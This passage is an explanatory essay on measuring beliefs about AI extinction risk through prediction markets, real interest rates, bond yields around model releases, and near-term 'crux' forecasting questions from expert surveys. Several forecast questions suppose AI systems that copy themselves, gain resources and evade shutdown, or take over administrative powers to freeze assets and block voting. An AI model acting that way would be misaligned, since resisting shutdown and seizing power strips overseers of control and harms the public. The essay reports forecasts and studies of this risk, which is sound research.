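Traders who disregard futures in which they are dead will also misprice contracts about ordinary events. The earlier example of a die that cancels all bets on a roll of 1 is a special case of a general formula. If *E* is the event and *X* is extinction before the contract settles, such traders will pay

P(*E*) × (1 − P(*X* given *E*)) / (1 − P(*X*)).

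This is the probability of the event among the futures in which humanity survives. It is higher than the true probability if the event makes extinction less likely, and lower if the event makes extinction more likely.

Suppose traders think there is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2030, but only a 10% chance if technology shares collapse first and funding for AI research runs out. If the chance of a collapse is 20%, a contract that pays $1 in a collapse should cost 20 cents. These traders will pay 20 × 0.9/0.7, or about 26 cents, because they can use the money only if they survive.

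The same distortion would raise the price of a bet that China will invade Taiwan, because factories there make about 90% of the most advanced chips and a war would slow AI down. It would also raise the price of a bet that the United States will tightly limit skilled immigration, and lower the price of a bet on an extremely deadly pandemic. The effect on a market about an AI safety law is less clear, because passing one might show that governments were being careful or that something had frightened them.

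The formula treats extinction as if it refunded traders' stakes. There is no actual refund, but traders who die lose nothing by having staked the money, unless they would otherwise have spent it before extinction. The formula also applies only if extinction comes before the contract settles. For example, if a president presses a button that will launch every missile three weeks later, a contract on whether the button is pressed pays immediately, so traders have no reason to discount it.

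Analysts cannot detect the distortion from a market's record, because they can check prices only in futures where people survive, and in those futures the distorted price is exactly right on average.

### Why doom or growth should raise interest rates

Extinction would make every contract that would pay out afterwards worthless, so comparing the prices of two such contracts reveals little about the risk. Interest rates are more promising because they compare the value of money now with the value of money later.

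In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people expect either extinction or explosive growth. People have little reason to save if they think they will soon be dead, and they would rather borrow and spend now if they think they will soon be rich. Either expectation leads to fewer lenders and more borrowers, which raises the interest borrowers have to pay.

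Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), starts from a textbook formula:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. People's impatience and their chance of dying both raise *ρ*, and *σ* depends on how willing they are to move spending between years. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the level at which Chow and colleagues would call AI transformative, gives 31%.

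A belief in doom raises *ρ* by roughly the perceived annual chance of extinction. Someone who sees a 50% chance within 20 years puts the risk at about 3.4% a year. If everyone thought that, a 20-year rate of 2% would rise to about 5.6%. But the median estimate at the Summit on Existential Security, which covers disempowerment as well as extinction, works out at only about 0.4% a year. Even if every investor shared that estimate and treated disempowerment as equivalent to death, the rate would rise only from 2% to 2.4%, and nobody could distinguish that rise from the effects of other things that move interest rates. The test can therefore detect a widespread fear that doom will come soon, but it can barely detect a fear that it will come sometime this century.

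When Chow and colleagues wrote their post, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not shown up in interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite the argument and note that Federal Reserve policymakers have debated what AI will do to rates.

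Reasonable evidence supports the link between real interest rates and expected growth. Chow and colleagues used growth and inflation forecasts from 89 countries, together with yields on inflation-linked bonds, and found that real rates are higher when forecasters expect faster growth. No country's population has ever expected extinction, so the argument that such an expectation would also affect real rates relies on theory and on studies of how people save when they are likely to die early.

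### What else could move the rate

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares "doom" with "bliss", a future so rich that nobody needs money. An extra dollar is worthless in both, so bond prices cannot distinguish them, and a high interest rate could mean that investors expect either one.

Growth might not raise rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth consists largely of new products, for example, people may still want extra money when they are rich because there are new things to buy, so they would have no reason to save less today. Chow and colleagues accept that growth of this kind could leave rates unchanged, but add that a risk of extinction would still raise them. Growth would also leave rates unchanged, and a risk of extinction would still raise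 them, if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours.

Maresca, whose simulated prediction markets appeared earlier, has produced one model in which AI raises interest rates and another in which it lowers them. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build wealth, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16% without any fear of extinction. In a later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go mostly to owners of risky assets, and buyers of safe bonds don't share in them.

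Uncertainty can also lower interest rates, because people save more when they fear a bad year. In Chow and colleagues' formula for uncertain growth, the rate falls by the variance of growth divided by 2*σ*². If *σ* is 0.5 and growth typically varies by 10 percentage points either way, the rate falls by two percentage points, enough to cancel the rise that a 2% annual risk of extinction would cause.

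### What happened to bonds when new models came out

Changes in interest rates around AI news may be easier to interpret than the level of rates. Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bond yields around 15 AI model release dates in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, though they should have risen if the new models made investors expect doom or rapid growth sooner.

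*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a July 2026 revision of the study, extended it to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The result held up fairly well. The revision compared the real dates with 5,000 random sets of dates from the same years, counting 15 trading days on each side of each date. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, changes this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, or 13% with 30 days on each side.

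They also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward, and by a smaller, insignificant amount around the other 13. So bond investors seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what we would expect if they feared doom.

Taken literally, the simplest model in the revision implies that the average release reduced either the annual chance of doom or bliss by about 0.098 percentage points or expected annual growth by 0.049 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a chance of at least 2.9% a year, or about 59% over 30 years. Hardly anyone would say that bond investors believed this in November 2022.

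Andrews and Farboodi ran a further test to distinguish the effects of doom and bliss from those of ordinary expectations. They compared the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds that pay on the same date. Doom or bliss would make both bonds worthless, so a change in the probability of either would not affect the ratio of their prices. For maturities of nine years or more the ratio did change, apparently because investors expected lower inflation in the long run. A change in the probability of doom could still explain part of the movement in bond prices, but not all of it.

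Several economists have suggested other explanations. AI might enrich people who save most of what they earn, and their savings would push interest rates down. Faster growth might also make government debt safer by raising tax revenue. Insurance against an American default did not become noticeably cheaper around the releases, which counts somewhat against the idea that government debt became safer.

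The finding may also depend on which models one counts. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models that anyone can download, bringing the total to 24 closed models and 23 open ones. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so the overall effect was roughly zero. The rise could reflect fear of an AI catastrophe, since some AI safety advocates consider open models more dangerous, but open models may also spread the profits more widely or lead more firms to borrow for their own computers. Björkegren found no meaningful difference according to whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their date, which is hard to reconcile with the pattern in the revised study.

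### Whether a pessimist can move the rate or profit from it

Interest rates depend on people's wealth as well as their beliefs. Suppose people who own 2% of the world's wealth see a 20% chance of extinction every year, and everyone else sees none. The average belief, weighted by wealth, is 0.4%, so these people would raise the rate by about 0.4 percentage points even if they all acted on their fears. Low rates are therefore evidence that most wealthy savers don't expect extinction soon, but they are almost no evidence about whether the few thousand people who work on AI risk are sincere.

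Some of those people may also, like Colbourn, keep long-term savings in case the world survives.

A pessimist who is right about extinction may still not make a profit. A 30-year inflation-protected bond that pays $100 at the end costs about $55 when the real rate is 2%. If the rate rises to 4%, the price falls to about $31. A pessimist could sell such a bond short, which means borrowing it, selling it for $55 and buying it back later for $31. But the pessimist benefits only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the $24 profit. If they remain calm until the last week, the pessimist will have paid for years to keep the position open and will die without collecting anything.

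The trade makes more sense for a pessimist who expects obvious warning signs several years before extinction. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone suddenly would do better to take out a long-term loan and spend the money.

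## Near-term questions used in place of extinction

Organisers can pay forecasters in the ordinary way for predicting what AI will do in the next few years, because people will be alive to check the answers and spend the money. A *proxy question* is one that will have an answer soon and should bear on extinction risk. If the answer would change someone's estimate of that risk, the question is a *crux* for that person.

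### What a good proxy needs

A question used in place of extinction has to be resolved early, and both sides have to accept the answer. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its standing panel, when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute decided that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. If the question had covered government restrictions on any AI model, including those already released, it would have been resolved within days.

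The two camps also have to disagree about the answer, or they will have nothing to bet on. And learning the answer has to noticeably change a person's estimate of extinction risk. Many questions that people would happily bet on don't meet this last requirement.

Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and a skeptic puts it at 0.12%. The pessimist also sees a 25% chance that testers will find, by 2030, an AI system that can copy itself and evade shutdown, while the skeptic sees a 10% chance. If the pessimist pays the skeptic 17 cents for a contract that pays $1 if they do, the pessimist expects to gain 8 cents and the skeptic expects to gain 7. Someone who only pretended to be a pessimist and really believed 10% would expect to lose 7 cents by buying the contract.

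Suppose the testers find such a system, and the pessimist's estimate of catastrophe rises to 25% and the skeptic's to 1%. The skeptic has lost the bet and now has an estimate about eight times as high as before, but the gap between the two estimates has widened from about 20 percentage points to 24. It has shrunk only as a ratio, from 167:1 to 25:1.

If the testers find nothing, both estimates should fall. A person's present estimate should equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely they think each one is. The pessimist must therefore drop to 18.3%, because 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 18.3% = 20%, and the skeptic must drop to 0.02%, which leaves a gap of 18.3 points. The gap today is 19.9 points, and the expected gap after the test is 19.7 points by the pessimist's odds and 18.9 by the skeptic's. Both were eager to bet on this question, but they can expect the answer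 to narrow the gap by only 1% to 5%.

The same averaging rule limits how far any question can be expected to bring two people's estimates together. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, or the estimate would already be above 0.1%. If the optimist and the pessimist gave the near-term event the same probability, the expected gap between their estimates of catastrophe wouldn't shrink at all, provided the pessimist remained more worried whatever happened.

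A bet on the testers' findings pays out the same whatever people conclude from them about the risk of catastrophe. A campaigner who privately puts that risk at 1% could therefore bet honestly on the findings and still publicly claim it is 20%.

### Twenty-two people looking for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration from April and May 2023, in which the institute paid people who strongly disagreed about AI to look for cruxes together. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year. Eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had given AI extinction less than 1% in the 2022 tournament. The organisers found eleven "concerned"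 participants mostly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and expected each of them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%.

Over eight weeks the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. By the end each camp could state the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. The concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how politicians and the public had responded to recent AI advances, not to anything the skeptics had told them.

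Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned 33 into questions for "flash" forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four into questions that got about an hour. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was, and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then used the averaging rule to calculate the implied probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

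To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much a forecaster could expect to learn from each. If the forecaster's estimate of catastrophe is *u* now, *u*₁ if the event happens and *u*₀ if it doesn't, and the event has probability *p*, the value of the answer is

*p* × *D*(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *p*) × *D*(*u*₀, *u*),

where *D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)). This is the expected improvement in the forecaster's logarithmic score. In one of their examples, Alice puts catastrophe at 20% and gives some event a 35% chance. She would move to 28% if it happened and 15.7% if it didn't. The answer is worth about 2% of what she would gain from an oracle that told her outright whether the catastrophe will occur. That was about as good as the leading questions got for the typical concerned participant.

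The table gives group medians for five of the events, all by 2030. Because they are medians, the figures in a row don't have to average out.

| Event | Its probability (concerned / skeptics) | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named safety researchers say their estimate has halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
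| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.10% |

The question about evaluators covered METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and any similar group. It was the best available question for reducing disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. In the median pair, a skeptic with the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9%. The two would be about 30 percentage points apart if the evaluators found these abilities and about 19 points apart if they did not. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate, using a logarithmic measure,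 that the answer should on average remove 5.35% of the disagreement, or about 1.2 of the 22.7 points. A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives a reduction of about one point.

Most of the expected narrowing comes from cases where the evaluators don't find these abilities, because years of progress without them would reassure the concerned group. If the evaluators did find them, most skeptics would be much more worried, but the median skeptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

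Each camp's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would assume that trusted peers had learned something. But the events in these questions are people stating probabilities, so people again have an incentive to posture. The five safety researchers would speak under their own names, and three of them could announce lower estimates because their employers preferred it. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't have changed their estimates anyway. The median pair could expect to end up about 10% further apart.

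Other questions would have worked well as bets but not as cruxes. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the American government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the median skeptic gave 10%. But in both camps, learning the answer would not change the median participant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

These numbers are rough because they come from 22 people and, in most cases, ten minutes' thought. Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. If the question is what they would conclude from an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may imagine a harmless incident that technically counts. They would then seem to disagree about what the event implied, even though they might draw the same conclusion from any actual case.

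### Cruxes from interviews

The low scores could mean that the participants missed the best questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically by interviewing 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. Some of these events mattered only if an earlier one had happened, so the answers formed a branching tree.

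The interviews produced 75 questions, which eight superforecasters rated. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

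Despite the ninefold difference, the values are still small. The best popular question was worth 0.28% of an oracle's answer. The best interview question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments failing to respond well, was worth 6.34%. The next best, worth 3.55%, was about whether AI systems will take over administrative powers by 2030 in ways that hurt many people. Examples include freezing assets belonging to at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or keeping 5% of its adults from voting in a national election.

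The popular questions set an easy standard for comparison because nobody had chosen them for what they would reveal about extinction. The eight raters were also mostly skeptical and cared most about visible harm, whereas the specialists put more weight on whether researchers can make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend. The top-rated question involves a trade-off, because it can show skeptics that AI is dangerous only after many people have died.

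### Smaller disasters and fast growth

Questions about less extreme disasters are easier to answer. In LEAP's ninth survey, held in May and June 2026, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035. They mostly had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

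Nearly everyone would survive such an event, so forecasters could collect their winnings. But superforecasters, usually the less worried group, gave it the higher probability, and an event that people already expect can't raise their estimate of extinction risk much. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Someone with that estimate who sees a 70% chance of the smaller disaster could raise the estimate to at most 0.54% if the disaster happened, since 0.7 × 0.54% already accounts for the whole 0.38%.

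The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
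| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts think the risk depends heavily on how capable AI becomes, but even if AI outperforms the best humans, the median expert gives a 90% chance that no AI catastrophe happens this century. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time.

Paying forecasters for accuracy would give them little reason to answer these questions honestly. Only one scenario can come true, so an organiser could never score the forecasts for the other. The 2030 forecasts can be scored soon, but the probabilities are so low that exaggerating them carries almost no penalty. On the $100 squared-error scale, a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is close to zero expects to lose about one cent.

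People can also bet on how much AI changes the economy. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of his bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, inflation-adjusted world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation. Quadrupling in 20 years would take average growth of about 7.2% a year.

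Karnofsky expects to break even if he thinks his chance of winning is one in six, or about 17%. His true threshold may be lower, because the loser has to pay within three months of a clear result, so Karnofsky could collect early while Caplan has to wait for the deadline. If the upheaval came ten years before the deadline and money earned 3% a year after inflation, the threshold would be about 13%.

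Caplan judges the bet, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that output reached either level. Caplan has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as goods that misaligned AI systems make for their own purposes. The bet therefore covers some futures in which people have lost control of AI, but not extinction, since the stakes are void if either man dies first. Because Karnofsky wins whether AI makes the world rich or wrecks it, his accepting the bet doesn't show which he thinks is more likely.

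Even without that ambiguity, a bet on growth wouldn't settle the argument about risk. The adversarial collaboration asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% among the concerned participants and 2% among the skeptics, and every concerned participant gave a higher figure than any skeptic, so the two groups could have bet heavily against each other. But if such growth happened, ten of the 22 participants would have become more worried about catastrophe, eight less worried, and four neither. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

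### What forecasters have already got wrong

Some of the proxy questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to results that AI later achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad and on three standard tests of language models.

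| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts did better on all four questions. After the Olympiad result alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should favor the experts' view of AI progress by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to one, but that is far too strong, because much of each result reflects the same surprise, that language models improved quickly.

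The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

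Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so the results favour neither the worried nor the unworried. But they are only weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant to those beliefs, because the questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy, and many asked about unlikely events that did not occur. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting no change. A high score may therefore reveal little about someone's judgement of AI.

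In 2025, LEAP's experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous problems in 2000, and only one had been solved by the time of the forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median estimate of 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

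The answer came about 14 years before the deadline. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a computer-checkable proof. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that, working with the company's model Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Kai Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that the proof has 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians checked it with several programs the next day.

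Under the squared-error rule, an expert who said 60% would earn $84 out of $100, one who said 81% about $96, and one who said 30% $51. The rule doesn't account for how early the answer came. If the chance of success were the same each year, a 60% forecast would have implied only about a 6% chance in the first year. Even after Navier–Stokes was solved, superforecasters on the panel gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

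In 2023, the adversarial collaboration had asked nearly the same question, whether AI would solve a Millennium problem, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture by 2030. This time the skeptics gave the higher probability, 20% compared with the concerned group's 10%. But neither group expected the answer to change its forecast of catastrophe much. The concerned group's median forecast was 20% if AI solved one by then and 23.8% if it didn't, while the skeptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%.

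Yudkowsky, who was apparently not one of the 22, judging by their aliases, reacted very differently. He wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks Yudkowsky could be right. He also thinks the ability to solve such problems might not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. The proof settled a question about what AI can do, but people still disagree about what it implies for human survival.

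### Why so little is left to bet on

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. They gave different probabilities for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but both groups expected it later than it happened, experts in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035.

Experts and superforecasters have since come to agree more closely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on LEAP's eighth survey, from April and May 2026. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity did, and a 24% chance that it will matter as much as agriculture. Superforecasters gave 34% and 23%. If the two groups bet on the electricity forecast at a price of 34.5 cents for a $1 payout, each side would expect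 to gain half a cent, and even a small trading fee could be more than that.

Where superforecasters and experts differ, superforecasters now sometimes expect faster progress. They predicted that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while experts predicted 2030. Both groups expected AI to reach the same success rate on tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that one model had reached that rate on tasks of three hours and six minutes.

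Most of LEAP's experts are not especially worried about extinction, so their agreement with superforecasters could be unrepresentative. But participants in the adversarial collaboration were chosen for their opposing views on extinction, and they also largely agreed about long-run capability. The concerned group's median forecast was an 88% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the skeptics' median was 90%. Yet the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by then, while the skeptics gave 0.02%.

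This suggests that the dispute is mainly about whether capable AI would cause extinction. Skeptics argued that killing everyone is very hard, that AI won't have much physical power until robotics has advanced for a long time, and that people will react to early signs of danger. Concerned participants replied that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The two camps also disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The camps gave similar chances, 40% among the concerned and 30% among skeptics, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years.

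A bet that ends in 2030 can't test most of this disagreement, but it can test predictions about how AI systems behave, such as whether they evade shutdown. The camps disagreed about those predictions, and most skeptics would have become more worried if the behavior appeared. The evaluators' question therefore ranked highest, although it was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the camps.

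Rosenberg and colleagues also found that concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, while a skeptic can point to the historical record. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation but still thought it a bad sign, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. This reader also suspected AI safety researchers of motivated belief, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

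Proxies allow one check on sincerity that doesn't require anyone to bet. Participants in the collaboration stated in advance how they would respond to certain events, and one of those events has now happened, so researchers could ask them again. Someone who said that an AI proof would leave their estimate at 20%, but who now says 40%, might have been posturing on either occasion. But they have also seen three more years of AI progress, and a ten-minute guess about one's own future opinion can easily be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues plan a similar comparison for their own questions once answers start to arrive in 2030.
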